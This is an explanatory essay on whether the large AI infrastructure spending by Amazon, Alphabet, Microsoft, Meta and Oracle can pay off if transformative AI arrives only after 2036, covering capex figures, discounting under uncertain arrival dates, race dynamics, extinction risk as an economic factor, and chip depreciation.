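# Whether large AI infrastructure investments can be justified if transformative AI arrives only after a decade

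## The spending and the question of a ten-year delay

AI infrastructure consists of the specialised chips used to train and run AI models, the buildings that house them, and the networking, cooling and power supply they need. Five American companies buy most of it: Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Together they invested about $155 billion in 2022 and will invest roughly $800 billion in 2026. Today's AI products bring in revenue, but part of the case for spending this much rests on the prospect of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did.

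The date of that change matters because the equipment does not last. *Follow the CAPEX*, a quarterly tally of the industry's spending, reports that Alphabet's servers generally have useful lives of six years (Fitzgerald, 2026). A server that enters service in late 2026 will reach the end of that life in 2032. If transformative AI comes only after 2036, the server will play no part in it, and ordinary earnings will have to cover its cost. Even an investor who thinks a ten-year delay unlikely, giving it perhaps one chance in four, needs to know whether those earnings would be enough.

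### Who buys, and who pays whom

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on assets that last more than a year. Some AI assets age quickly and others slowly. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet put about 65% of its investment in technical infrastructure into servers and networking equipment and the remaining 35% into data centres, which have useful lives of seven to 40 years. The short-lived share was higher at Microsoft, where about three quarters of the $45.2 billion invested that quarter bought assets such as processors, according to 陆 (2026), in *微软最新财报出炉*, a Chinese news story on the company's results.

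These buyers are in the middle of a chain of payments. A customer, such as a law firm, pays for a chatbot subscription from an AI lab, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic that trains leading models and sells access to them. The lab pays a data-centre owner for computing, and the owner has already paid a chip maker such as Nvidia. The five companies above, known in the industry as hyperscalers, are the largest owners. OpenAI, for example, trained its GPT-6 Astra model at Oracle's Abilene site. Oracle delivered 131,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI calculation) there in a single quarter, according to 龙's *甲骨文电话会*, a Chinese account of Oracle's September call with analysts.

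Some companies occupy several links at once. Alphabet designs chips, owns data centres, trains the Gemini models and offers them to its own search users. Meta builds largely for its own products. Smaller data-centre firms, often called neoclouds, sell computing to the hyperscalers. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) add up the capex of four neoclouds (CoreWeave, Crusoe, IREN and Lambda) and of xAI, a lab that owns its data centres, and get about $17 billion for 2024 and $38 billion for 2025. This spending is additional to the hyperscalers' own capex, because a hyperscaler that rents from a neocloud books the rent as a running cost.

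A chip maker is paid when it delivers the chips, but the data-centre owner needs years to earn back the price, so high profits at a chip maker are poor evidence that the chips will pay for themselves. A common rough test for the owner is the payback period, the time an asset needs to earn back its purchase price, ignoring interest. A rack of servers that costs $1 million and earns $250,000 a year above its running costs has a payback period of four years. Ignoring interest makes slow projects look better than they are, because a dollar that arrives in ten years is worth less than a dollar today.

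Much of the building is also ahead of demand from end customers. Wachter and Wachter base their estimate of Amazon's 2027 capex partly on commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic to use Amazon's Trainium chips. OpenAI has committed to two gigawatts of capacity and Anthropic to five, measured by the electricity the capacity draws. The labs can keep those commitments only if their customers or investors supply the cash.

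### How much they spend

The table's annual series and 2027 estimates come from Wachter and Wachter, who worked mainly from company filings and earnings statements. The October column uses the later guidance that Fitzgerald collected for four of the firms and keeps the June figure for Oracle.

| Capex, $ billions | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (June forecast) | 2026 (October guidance) | 2027 (estimate) |
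|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 83 | 132 | 200 | 220 | 285 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 53 | 91 | 180 | 195–205 | 255 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 44 | 65 | 175 | 170 | 250 |
| Meta | 31 | 39 | 72 | 135 | 135–145 | 195 |
| Oracle | 5 | 7 | 21 | 65 | 65 (June figure) | 105 |
| Total | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 785–805 | 1,090 |
| Share of US GDP | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | about 2.5% | 3.4% |

Spending stayed flat in 2023, then rose by 51% in 2024 and 69% in 2025, and the June forecasts implied that it would nearly double in 2026. Wachter and Wachter put the peak of the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s at about 1.5% of US GDP. The five firms' spending was just under that share of GDP in 2025 and is now far above it. Their ratios are approximate because the companies report worldwide spending, not US spending alone.

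The autumn results pushed the totals up. The four firms other than Oracle spent over $210 billion between July and September, 84% more than a year earlier. *Oracle Q1 Results* (Holloway, 2026) reports that Oracle plans capex of $90–95 billion for the financial year ending in May 2027, less than the $105 billion in the table's last column. Oracle expects its own net cash outlay to be no more than $70 billion, because under some of its newer contracts customers pay in advance or bring their own hardware. Amazon and Alphabet have both told investors to expect substantially higher capex in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks the four firms will probably spend a trillion dollars that year.

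Published totals differ mostly because analysts count different companies. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* lists $777 billion for 2026. The research firm TrendForce adds four Chinese companies, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, to the American five and estimates $957 billion for 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion for 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. Figures for a single firm also vary with the definition of capex used. Amazon's 2025 capex is $132 billion in the table but $128 billion in D'Innocenzio (2026), *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*.

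Not all of the money goes into AI. Amazon's $220 billion for 2026 includes robots and satellites, and the $155 billion spent in 2022 paid for warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud computing as well as early AI work. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) overstates AI spending by treating the four largest firms' whole capex as AI-related. Subtracting the 2022 level from the October figures gives a crude correction, leaving roughly $630–650 billion for 2026.

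In the consensus forecasts that Vanguard compiled, the companies' annual spending rises to about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then stays between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion through 2030. The total from 2026 through 2030 is about $5.4 trillion. If transformative AI arrives only after 2036, the companies will have spent all of that at least five years earlier.

Until recently, the hyperscalers could pay for their building out of their own profits. Free cash flow, the cash a company has left from its operations after capital spending, came to $209 billion for the four largest firms in the year to September 2025. A year later it was $62 billion, and Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each had negative free cash flow in the latest quarter. The hyperscalers now also need money from lenders and buyers of new shares.

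### How the builders explain it

The companies differ widely in how much they rely on transformative AI to explain their spending. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors in October that Amazon Web Services, its cloud division, could grow by more than 40% in each of the next two years and reach a trillion dollars of annual revenue within five to ten years. The division took in $46 billion in the third quarter, or $184 billion at a yearly rate. To reach a trillion, it would have to grow by about 18% a year for ten years or about 40% a year for five. Both rates are demanding for a business of that size, but Jassy presented his forecast as one for a cloud company, and it ends at about the same time as a ten-year delay would. Fitzgerald, who counts mentions of superintelligence, found none in Amazon's or Alphabet's remarks that quarter.

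Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, gave a plainer reason. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) quotes her as saying that the company still has more demand than it can supply. Meta is the exception. In Meta's third-quarter release (Meta, 2026), Mark Zuckerberg described the company's progress as steps towards "personal superintelligence for everyone" and said its investments were paying off. Over the year, Meta's revenue had grown by 26% and its costs by 68%, and its operating margin had fallen from 40% to 20%.

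These statements are weak evidence of what the boards believe. Executives on earnings calls have good reason to talk about next year's sales rather than superintelligence, even if their companies' planning documents discuss it. A shortage of computing capacity in 2026 also does not show that customers will want equipment that enters service in 2029.

### When forecasters expect transformative AI

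A timeline, in this field, is a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive, given as a date or as probabilities over possible dates. Most published timelines are for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is slightly different. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) define AGI mainly as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. This definition is about capability, so AGI could arrive before enough businesses use it to transform the economy.

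Their review summarizes forecasts as of early 2026. Some credible forecasters, including leaders of the AI labs, expected AGI within one to four years. Prediction markets and models that extrapolate from growth in computing power had central estimates in the 2030s. In the latest large survey of AI researchers, by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

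The survey figures need care because the answers date from 2023, although the paper came out in 2025, and because changes in question wording can move answers by ten to 15 years. The median for human-level machines had also moved 13 years closer since the previous survey, a year earlier. The markets and computing-based models are more recent, but they too predate the AI models released during 2026. Revisions had mostly moved towards earlier dates, so a survey taken now might well give shorter timelines. Sarma and colleagues also name events that should make people with long timelines reconsider, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects without help.

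Views of the economic effect range just as widely, and Wachter and Wachter compare two of them. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, by about 0.7 percentage points over ten years. On that estimate, AI would bring nothing like an industrial revolution before the mid-2030s. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic and so has a stake in the answer, envisions the industry spending "multiple trillions" of dollars a year on infrastructure by 2028 or 2029. The consensus in Vanguard's series for those years is $1.1–1.2 trillion, well short of even $2 trillion, so the analysts behind it do not seem to expect the spending Amodei envisions.

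Central estimates put transformative AI in the 2030s, so an arrival after 2036 is well within the range that serious forecasters consider. If the lab leaders are right, it will not take that long.

### Three ways to wait ten years

Transformative AI could be delayed until after 2036 for several reasons, and equipment bought in 2026 would fare differently in each case. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages that forecasts often treat as one: a capability exists, businesses deploy it, and society changes as a result. A delay at any of these stages postpones transformative AI.

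On the steady-growth path, models improve and customers and revenue grow at an ordinary pace each year, but AI does not transform the economy until after 2036. Jassy's forecast for Amazon's cloud would easily fit this path. Data-centre owners replace their chips as they wear out or become outdated, and the main risk is that revenue grows more slowly than the owners assumed when they placed their orders.

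The plateau path, in which capability and revenue stall for years before a late breakthrough, is harsher. If progress stops in 2028, customers keep paying for what already works but have little reason to pay for more, while hyperscalers are still receiving equipment they ordered before the stall. A breakthrough in, say, 2037 would benefit the companies still in business, and it would run on chips that nobody has designed yet. Buildings and grid connections from the 2020s might still be useful then.

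On the slow-adoption path, very capable models arrive soon, but the economy takes a decade to make full use of them. Firms must reorganise their work around the models, regulators must approve new uses, and managers must learn what they can safely delegate. The researchers in the survey predicted a strong version of this path, placing full automation 69 years after the machines that would make it possible. Revenue rises on this path but lags behind what the models can do. The delay is on the customers' side, so a company cannot shorten it by buying more chips.

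The paths may be hard to tell apart early on. A disappointing year for AI revenue in 2028 would fit a plateau or slow adoption, but it might also be only a pause in steady growth. Companies have to order equipment before they know which path they are on.

### Justified for whom

The spending may be justified for the firm that builds the infrastructure, for the shareholders and lenders who fund it, or for society as a whole, without being justified for all three.

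A firm deciding whether to build should weigh the cost of the equipment against both what it will bring in and what the firm would lose by not building. Alphabet's search revenue grew by 19% in the first quarter of 2026 and by 12% in the third. Business Standard attributes the slowdown to users reading Gemini's summaries and skipping the traditional page of links. If users are moving to AI answers anyway, Alphabet may be right to build data centres that keep them on its own service, even if each answer earns less than a traditional search did.

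Shareholders can lose money even if the data centres fill with customers, because the price they paid for the shares may have assumed something better. In October Google's cloud revenue more than doubled from a year earlier, but earnings and total revenue missed expectations, and Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13% in a day, erasing about $500 billion of market value. Lenders receive interest and their money back but no share of the gains if AI transforms the economy, so they care whether the borrower can keep repaying them through a long wait.

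The value of the spending to society includes gains that sellers don't capture, such as the time a user saves with a free chatbot, and harms for which chip buyers don't fully compensate others. Residents and politicians in several places have turned against data centres, and Amazon has promised more than $1 billion over five years to the communities that host its data centres. Whether the spending makes financial sense depends on the returns to the builders and their funders. Both groups could earn disappointing returns from a boom that still leaves the public with cheap computing.

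## What a distant payoff is worth today

A dollar invested at 8% a year grows to about $2.16 in ten years. Turned around, the same sum shows that a dollar due in ten years is worth only about 46 cents today, because 46 cents invested now would grow into that dollar. The general formula for the present value (PV) of an amount X due in t years is

PV = X / (1 + r)^t

where r is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which an investor marks down future money. At a discount rate of 15%, the dollar due in ten years is worth about 25 cents.

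The choice of discount rate matters more as the wait gets longer. Raising the discount rate from 8% to 15% lowers today's value of a dollar due in two years from 86 cents to 76, and of a dollar due in 20 years from 21 cents to 6. An investment's net present value (NPV) is the discounted value of everything it will earn, minus its cost. If the NPV is negative, investors would do better to put their money into something else of similar risk.

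### Which discount rate to use

The discount rate is also the return investors require. Companies usually combine the interest they pay lenders and the return shareholders expect into one figure, the weighted average cost of capital. LPL Financial (2026), a brokerage, gives the usual rule that an investment creates value if it earns more than this figure and destroys value if it earns less.

Published studies use quite different discount rates for AI. For the US stock market as a whole, Wachter and Wachter get a rate of about 8% after inflation by adding a 5% premium for the risk of shares to a 2.7% yield on inflation-protected government bonds. For AI equipment they require a 15% return, against 5% for other capital, and they check their results at 10%. The 15% comes from the asset manager Vanguard, which gives a range of 10% to 25%. Epoch AI, a research group, uses the average cost of capital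 for the computer services industry in its estimates of data-centre costs. The post *The biggest bet in history* starts from 15% and also tries 8% as a more favourable assumption.

Vanguard's outlook for 2026 shows how much the result depends on the discount rate. Its analysts took $3.1 trillion of AI investment from 2025 through 2027, including research spending, and projected 25 years of operating profit from it. At a 15% rate, with shareholders keeping 40% of the value created, the NPV was about –$0.9 trillion. At 10%, it was +$4.1 trillion if shareholders kept 70% and –$1.0 trillion if they kept 20%. Interpolating between those two cases gives roughly +$1 trillion at 10% with the original 40% share, so lowering the rate by five percentage points is enough to turn the loss into a gain.

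Investors require a higher return from AI projects than from government bonds, partly because AI projects tend to do well when the economy does well. An asset that pays off when its owners are already rich, and fails when they need money, has to offer a higher average return. For this reason, the possibility of further AI booms raises the extra return on shares by about three percentage points in Wachter and Wachter's model.

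Investors may instead accept a lower return on AI shares because the shares insure them against losing income to AI. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), a paper that AI agents mostly wrote to a Federal Reserve economist's specification, models a sudden AI advance that makes the economy 50% larger but halves the typical household's share of it. The household's consumption falls by a quarter, while AI companies pay larger dividends. If such an advance has a 1% chance of happening each year, AI shares in the model trade at about twice the price of other shares, relative to dividends. The risk of human extinction weakens this effect, because nobody would be left to receive the dividends.

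The disagreement is about whether typical investors would be richer or poorer after transformative AI arrived. Chen's argument is a reason to doubt that 15% is right for every shareholder, but it hardly applies to lenders.

An analyst also has to avoid counting the same risk twice. The chance that a project fails belongs in the forecast of its earnings, but companies often add a few percentage points to the discount rate to allow for optimistic forecasts. If the 15% includes such an allowance, an analyst whose forecast already accounts for the chance of failure should use a lower rate.

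### When the date is uncertain

Nobody knows when transformative AI will come, so a calculation with a single date is too simple. Suppose instead that it has the same chance h of arriving in each year, given that it has not arrived yet. Statisticians call h a hazard rate. Let V be today's value of a prize of 1 that the investor receives on arrival. A year from now, either the prize has arrived, with probability h, or the investor is back at the starting point with a claim that is again worth V. Discounting that year gives

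V = [h + (1 – h)V] / (1 + r)

and solving for V gives V = h / (h + r).

With h at 4% and r at 8%, the prize is worth 0.04/0.12, or about 0.33. With r at 15%, it is worth about 0.21. The 4% comes from Wachter and Wachter, who infer from share prices that, after 2030, there is about a 4% chance each year that the AI sector's productivity will jump again by a factor of 2.7. That is slightly different from the chance of transformative AI, since a jump of that size might fall short of it.

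If the investor knew that the payoff could not come for ten years, and that the yearly chance would apply only after that, the ordinary ten-year discount would reduce the value to 0.15 at an 8% discount rate and 0.05 at 15%.

| Yearly chance of arrival | Chance starts now, r = 8% | Chance starts now, r = 15% | Nothing for ten years, r = 8% | Nothing for ten years, r = 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
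| 10% | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| 25% | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.15 |

The bottom row roughly matches one of the more aggressive public forecasts. Wachter and Wachter report that in March 2026 the median forecast for AGI on Metaculus, a forecasting site, was about 2028, and that the middle half of the distribution ran from late 2026 to 2031. A constant 25% chance a year gives nearly the same spread.

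Most of the present value of a payoff from transformative AI comes from the early years, even when early arrival is unlikely. If the chance of arrival is 4% each year, the chance of arrival within ten years is only about one in three. Yet those ten years account for 69% of the present value at a discount rate of 8%, and for 84% at 15%. An investor betting on transformative AI is therefore mostly paying for the possibility that it comes soon, which a ten-year delay removes.

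A long wait would also change the forecast. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019), a machine-learning paper, explains that a known hazard rate leads to ordinary discounting, while uncertainty about the rate produces a differently shaped curve, because each uneventful year is evidence that the true rate is low. Suppose an investor's average guess for h is 25% and the uncertainty around it has the exponential shape that the paper discusses. After ten years without transformative AI, the average guess should be about 7%. The table's last two columns leave out this effect, so they are too generous for an unsure investor. The lower estimate would be sensible on the plateau path but could be misleading on the steady-growth path, where models would have kept improving and might be close to transformative AI.

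### The argument from an enormous prize

Discounting alone does not defeat the case for spending. *Will all this AI investment pay off?*, an essay for investors, describes the view that AGI will automate all human labour and might be worth a quadrillion dollars (a thousand trillion), or ten quadrillion, so "ANY amount of investment" that results in it is worthwhile. investingLive's *Whoever develops artificial general intelligence first wins the whole game* (2024) calls it a common sentiment that no amount of money is too much to spend on chips, servers and staff.

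Even at a high discount rate of 15% a year, a quadrillion dollars due in ten years is worth about $247 trillion today. That is about 46 times the $5.4 trillion that analysts expect the largest companies to invest from 2026 through 2030. Someone who expects a payoff that large can therefore justify the investment despite the delay.

In some models, the payoff is infinite. Wachter and Wachter's formula for the value of AI firms gives a finite answer only if the sector's expected growth stays below the discount rate. With a 15% discount rate, the yearly chance of another productivity jump has to stay below about 9%, and with a 10% rate, below 5.9%. They can assume a 50% chance only because they limit it to two years. No sector can outgrow the discount rate forever, so an infinite answer is better read as a sign that the formula no longer works than as a reason to spend without limit.

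The argument for spending any amount needs five premises:

1. Spending today brings transformative AI nearer.
2. The spender survives until it arrives.
3. The spender gets a share of the prize.
4. Property and money keep their meaning afterwards.
5. Waiting would cost more than spending now.

### Bringing the date nearer

If transformative AI would come eventually anyway, the only benefit of today's spending is having it sooner. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the last stretch of development, starting when AI can automate machine-learning engineering. In the model, computing capacity doubles every six months, and a lab has to quadruple the computing it uses for research to double its pace. A lab that puts half of its computing into research finishes in 18 months, and one that puts in a quarter finishes in 22.1 months. Halving the share adds only about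 four months because the slower lab has more computing by the time it reaches the later stages.

Receiving a payoff four months earlier raises its present value by about 3% at a discount rate of 8%, or 5% at 15%. Gan assumed the link between computing and progress rather than estimating it from data, so the numbers are only illustrative. Someone who expects a payoff of a quadrillion dollars can also answer that 3% of it is $30 trillion.

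A more serious doubt is that AGI may depend on something other than more computing. *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina* observes that companies are concentrating on one approach, scaling up language models and tuning them with reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). If AGI needs a scientific discovery, that concentration will have been a mistake. The best reply is that the approach has worked so far. Sarma and colleagues link the shift towards earlier forecasts to observable trends in computing, investment and capability. Researchers looking for a new idea would also need computers to test it.

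The record supports the premise better for the next few years than for a longer period. If transformative AI has still not arrived by 2036, after many trillions of dollars of investment, that spending will have produced less progress than its advocates hoped. It might still have brought the date forward, and moving it from 2045 to 2037 would raise the present value of the payoff from 23 to 43 cents on the dollar at an 8% discount rate. Most of the chips bought in 2026 would be retired by then, so they could contribute only through what researchers learned from using them.

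### Surviving and getting a share

A company that has a 5% chance of failing each year has a 60% chance of lasting ten years. The failure rate works much like an addition to the discount rate. If d is the yearly chance of failure, the prize is worth approximately h / (h + r + d). In the example with h at 4% and r at 8%, a 5% failure rate lowers the value from 0.33 to about 0.24. *Will all this AI investment pay off?* guesses that investors' patience with a company like OpenAI would run out by about 2040.

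The hyperscalers have a good answer to this because they have large businesses that do not depend on transformative AI. *The biggest bet in history* suggests that Google could probably absorb the loss if its investment failed. It also suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic might risk their existence for a chance to own the future, but that the hyperscalers would not. The premise is therefore fairly safe for Google and much less safe for a lab that needs new funding every year or two.

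Companies that survive until transformative AI arrives may still not be the ones that profit most from it. Vanguard points out that most of today's leading AI investors were unknown or did not exist in the 1990s, and that many of that decade's star technology companies faded after 2000 even though people kept adopting the internet. In 2013 Nvidia was only the 380th-largest company in the S&P 500 share index. The company that builds transformative AI in 2037 may not exist yet, and it could rent computing from today's data-centre owners while keeping most of the gains. The bond manager PIMCO is also uncertain which part of the supply chain will capture the value.

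Judging by the past, innovators could keep only a small share of the prize. *The biggest bet in history* cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators kept about 2.2% of the total benefit from innovation in American business between 1948 and 2001. The same share of a quadrillion-dollar prize would be $22 trillion. If the prize were certain to arrive in ten years, that $22 trillion would be worth about $10.2 trillion today at a discount rate of 8%, and $5.4 trillion at 15%. Analysts expect $5.4 trillion of investment through 2030. The claim that any amount is worthwhile therefore does not hold at the historical share, even for a quadrillion-dollar prize.

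Supporters of the investment can reply that AI differs from ordinary innovations because few companies can afford to compete at the frontier, and a seller whose product replaces workers directly may be able to charge a large part of the wages it saves. At the 70% share in Vanguard's most favourable case, the payoff would again be far larger than the spending. But *Will all this AI investment pay off?* expresses doubt that any government would let one company's shareholders take nearly all the wealth in the world, and gives only a 20% chance that investors could keep enough to justify unlimited spending.

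### Money after the transformation

Even if the investment succeeds and the company owns a large part of the result, its owners benefit only if owning things is still useful. David Krueger, in testimony to Canada's parliament published by openparliament.ca, accepted that belief in AGI within a few years would justify the investment, but added, "If it kills everybody, it will kill the investors". Less drastically, a society with abundant free goods might tax away AI fortunes or stop using money for most purposes.

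The objection is weaker than it sounds for a purely financial investor. If everyone dies, all investments are worth nothing, so the possibility gives no reason to prefer bonds to AI shares. The investor only has to multiply the payoff by the chance of survival. Some things would also stay scarce. *Will all this AI investment pay off?* gives the example of Manhattan townhouses, which society would still have to allocate somehow, and puts the chance that money persists at 90%. If AI did take most people's incomes, owning part of an AI company could matter more than it does now, as in Chen's model.

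Society as a whole has to weigh the extinction risk itself. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that, with a discount rate of 3% and a realistic degree of risk aversion (1.5), humanity should develop transformative AI that raises economic growth to 30% a year only if the one-off risk of extinction is below 0.28%. The limit is so low because each extra dollar adds less to a person's welfare than the one before. At that degree of risk aversion, welfare has a ceiling in the standard formula. Quadrupling a person's consumption gives half the improvement that unlimited wealth could bring, and multiplying it by 100 gives nine tenths. Even enormous economic gains therefore add only a limited amount of welfare, which has to be weighed against the risk of losing everything people already have.

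### The cost of waiting

Companies often justify spending now by the danger of coming second. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, works out how far that fear could push them. In the model, two rivals each decide whether to deploy AGI first. Deployment costs the leader I and succeeds with probability π, in which case the prize is V and the follower gets a share S of it. If it fails, both suffer a loss D. The expected payoffs are

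Leader: (1 – S)πV – (1 – π)D – I

Follower: SπV – (1 – π)D

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it drops out when a player compares leading with following. For example, let the cost be 1, the chance of success one half, the disaster loss 4 and the follower's share zero. With a prize of 4, the leader expects to lose 1 and the follower expects to lose 2, so both players would rather lead even though leading has a negative NPV. This happens for any prize between 2 and 6. If the follower received 40% of the prize, neither player would rush into a deployment with a negative NPV, whatever the prize's size.

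Tan's result shows that a race can make a losing investment rational for each company, but not that the investment is worthwhile. Wachter and Wachter similarly argue that in a winner-take-all contest, each hyperscaler invests as if it might win, and together they invest more than would be best for the group. Gan's model suggests how large this effect could be. Three racing labs finish in 18 months, but they would take 69 months if they could agree on a common pace that maximised their joint payoff, including the risk of catastrophe. A fund that owns shares in all the competitors gains little when one of them beats another.

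A ten-year delay weakens the case for hurrying, because a company that builds less in 2027 can still compete for a payoff that arrives in 2037. The best counterargument is that an early lead may last, since customers, experienced engineers and grid connections take years to acquire. These advantages justify some early spending, but not necessarily the most expensive kind, and while chips are improving, a company that waits can buy better ones.

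### Odds and the size of the bet

*Will all this AI investment pay off?* multiplies rough guesses for most of these conditions to get about 2%: 70% that today's companies build AGI soon enough, 20% for picking the right one of five labs, 80% for avoiding extinction, 90% for money persisting and 20% for being allowed to keep enough of the gains. The author admits that the guesses are very uncertain, and they leave out whether extra spending changes anything. Buying all five labs raises the odds to about 10%, but the investor also has to pay for the four losers.

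A high expected payoff does not by itself justify an unlimited stake. A 2% chance of a quadrillion dollars is worth $20 trillion on average, before discounting. But the Kelly criterion, a standard rule for sizing bets so that wealth grows fastest in the long run, never recommends staking a larger fraction of one's wealth than the probability of winning, so the limit for this bet is 2% of wealth, however large the prize. A pension fund with a small part of its money in AI shares can stay within such a limit, but a lab that has committed all its resources to AI cannot, and it needs customers who will pay for its models during the wait.

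## How long chips, buildings and models keep earning

A chip has a physical life, an accounting life and an economic life, which can differ by years. The physical life ends when the chip breaks. The accounting life is the number of years over which the owner spreads the purchase price in its published accounts. The economic life lasts as long as the chip earns more than it costs to run. Economic depreciation, the yearly fall in what an asset can earn or sell for, determines how much of today's equipment would still be worth having after a ten-year delay.

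Chips rarely break before they become outdated. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, reports that Google's cloud service switched off its last P100 processors in September 2026, nine years after Nvidia launched the chip, and that Microsoft's cloud service retired the V100 eight years after its launch. Both chips still worked, though individual cards may have been younger than these ages.

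Critics often cite a chip failure rate of 9% a year. It comes from a 54-day period when Meta trained a Llama model on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, and faulty processors or memory interrupted the training 220 times. Most memory errors clear after a restart, so Zeoli prefers replacement records from Delta, an academic computing cluster. Technicians there replaced 0.36% of A100s (the H100's predecessor) and 0.82% of H100s per year. Those rates are based on only six replacements, and failures may become more common with age. But even at five times the H100 rate, about two thirds of the chips would still work after ten years.

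### The dispute over accounting lives

Microsoft and Alphabet spread the cost of their servers over six years, Meta over five and a half, and Amazon over five or six depending on the equipment. Three or four years used to be common, according to *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026).

A longer accounting life raises reported profit at first. In *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, Rajgopal (2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip. The company records an expense of $10,000 a year if it spreads the cost over four years, or $5,000 a year if it spreads it over eight. Net present value is calculated from cash flows, so changing the accounting life does not make the investment better or worse, but it can mislead shareholders about how well the investment is going.

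Michael Burry, the investor who predicted the 2008 housing collapse, calls the longer depreciation lives a common form of fraud. He estimates that the large technology companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. For comparison, the four largest were recording about $116 billion of depreciation a year by June 2026, according to *AI支出热潮是否正在埋下“贬值定时炸弹”？*, a Chinese news report by 李. Space Daily reports that Burry and Mihir Kshirsagar, a Princeton researcher, think the chips realistically last two or three years.

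Nvidia defended chip lifespans of four to six years in November 2025, citing usage data. Alphabet's head of infrastructure has said its seven- and eight-year-old chips are fully in use. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued in November 2026 that better software keeps old hardware productive. Fortune (2025) reports the same argument from Alpine Macro, a research firm that has no chips of its own to depreciate.

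Amazon's accounts give the critics some support. In early 2025 the company cut the useful life it assumes for some equipment from six years to five because of the pace of progress in AI, and it took a charge of about $920 million for equipment it was retiring early. *AI Capex Arms Race* (Dubach, 2026) reports that Amazon expected the shorter life to reduce its 2025 operating income by a further $700 million. In the same reporting season, however, Meta lengthened the assumed life of most of its servers.

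Cooper does not think such differences show dishonesty. An asset's accounting life is how long a particular company expects to use it, and companies replace equipment on different schedules. A firm that sells its servers after three years should also subtract the expected resale price from the cost it spreads over those years, which narrows the gap in annual expense with a firm that keeps them for six. If a company assumes too long a life, it will eventually have to report a loss or a higher expense.

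Even if six years is a fair estimate of a chip's useful life, spreading its cost evenly over that period may overstate today's profits, because chips earn more in their early years. Zeoli gives the example of an H100 that cost $40,000 in late 2023, including its share of the server and network. Rented out 70% of the time at each year's prices, it earned $32,500 after running costs in its first year, $17,800 in its second and $14,700 in its third. If it earns about $12,000 in each of the next three years, half of its six-year earnings will come from the first two years, but the depreciation charge will be the same $6,667 every year.

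While a company is expanding quickly, most of its chips are young and earning well, so this even depreciation charge looks small relative to earnings. In Zeoli's model, depreciation equals 31% of a fleet's cash earnings if the fleet grows by 50% a year, and 40% if it does not grow. On the plateau path, the companies would lose about nine percentage points of margin even if no chips failed and rents fell no faster than before.

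### How fast chips lose value

Resale prices and rents are better evidence than company accounts. *DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports second-hand prices collected during the building of a working 128-chip cluster from used V100s. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) converts the useful lives in the companies' accounts into yearly depreciation rates, using a multiple that the US statistics agency uses for equipment. The table compares these figures with Zeoli's A100 rents.

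| Evidence | Start | Latest | Average yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 resale price, 2020 to 2026 | $12,000 | $1,900 | 27% |
| V100 resale price, 2018 to 2026 | $10,000 | $60 | 48% |
| A100 hourly rent, 2020 to 2026 | $4.10 | $1.02–1.58 | 18% |
| Accounting lives of five to six years | – | – | 24–28% |

A loss of 25% a year is therefore a reasonable assumption for a chip's first six years. The last row supports it least, because it is calculated from the useful lives that companies assume in their accounts, which may be too long. The rent row understates the loss because it leaves out the cost of running an A100, which is about 40 cents an hour. If that cost has not changed, the owner's income after paying it has fallen by 17% to 26% a year.

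A constant 25% annual decline probably overstates the value of older chips. At that rate, a V100 would keep about a tenth of its launch price after nearly eight years, but its actual price was 0.6% of the launch price. The curves that Cao and colleagues fitted to both chips also get steeper with age. They had no prices for the first three or four years, when few owners were selling, so the early part of each curve is a guess.

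### Replacing old capacity and adding new

If chips lose value quickly, much of the industry's spending only makes up for that loss. In *When Will AI Be Both Powerful and Profitable?* (April 2026), Chris Brightman of the investment firm Research Affiliates estimates this effect for the $650 billion of capital spending then expected that year from Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. If AI hardware has an economic life of three years, only about $215 billion of that spending adds to the value of the companies' equipment. Even with a seven-year life, the share would be below 60%.

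The three-year figure comes from a calculation for the H100. Tully (2026), in *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race*, reports that the chip made a profit of $36,000 in its second year and lost more than $4,400 in its fourth. Both figures count depreciation and an 8% charge for the money tied up in the chip as costs. But the owner has already paid for the chip by year four and will keep renting it out as long as the rent exceeds the running cost, as Brightman acknowledges. Three years is better understood as the period in which the chip earns a good return than as its whole useful life.

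The result also depends on unrepresentative rents. Brightman reports that H100 rents had dropped below $1 an hour in early 2026, but that figure is for short rentals on the open market. Most customers sign longer contracts, which were priced at $2.35 an hour in March. In Brightman's calculation, the chip is in use 60% of the time, or 5,256 hours a year, so a rent about 84 cents an hour higher would have erased the fourth-year loss.

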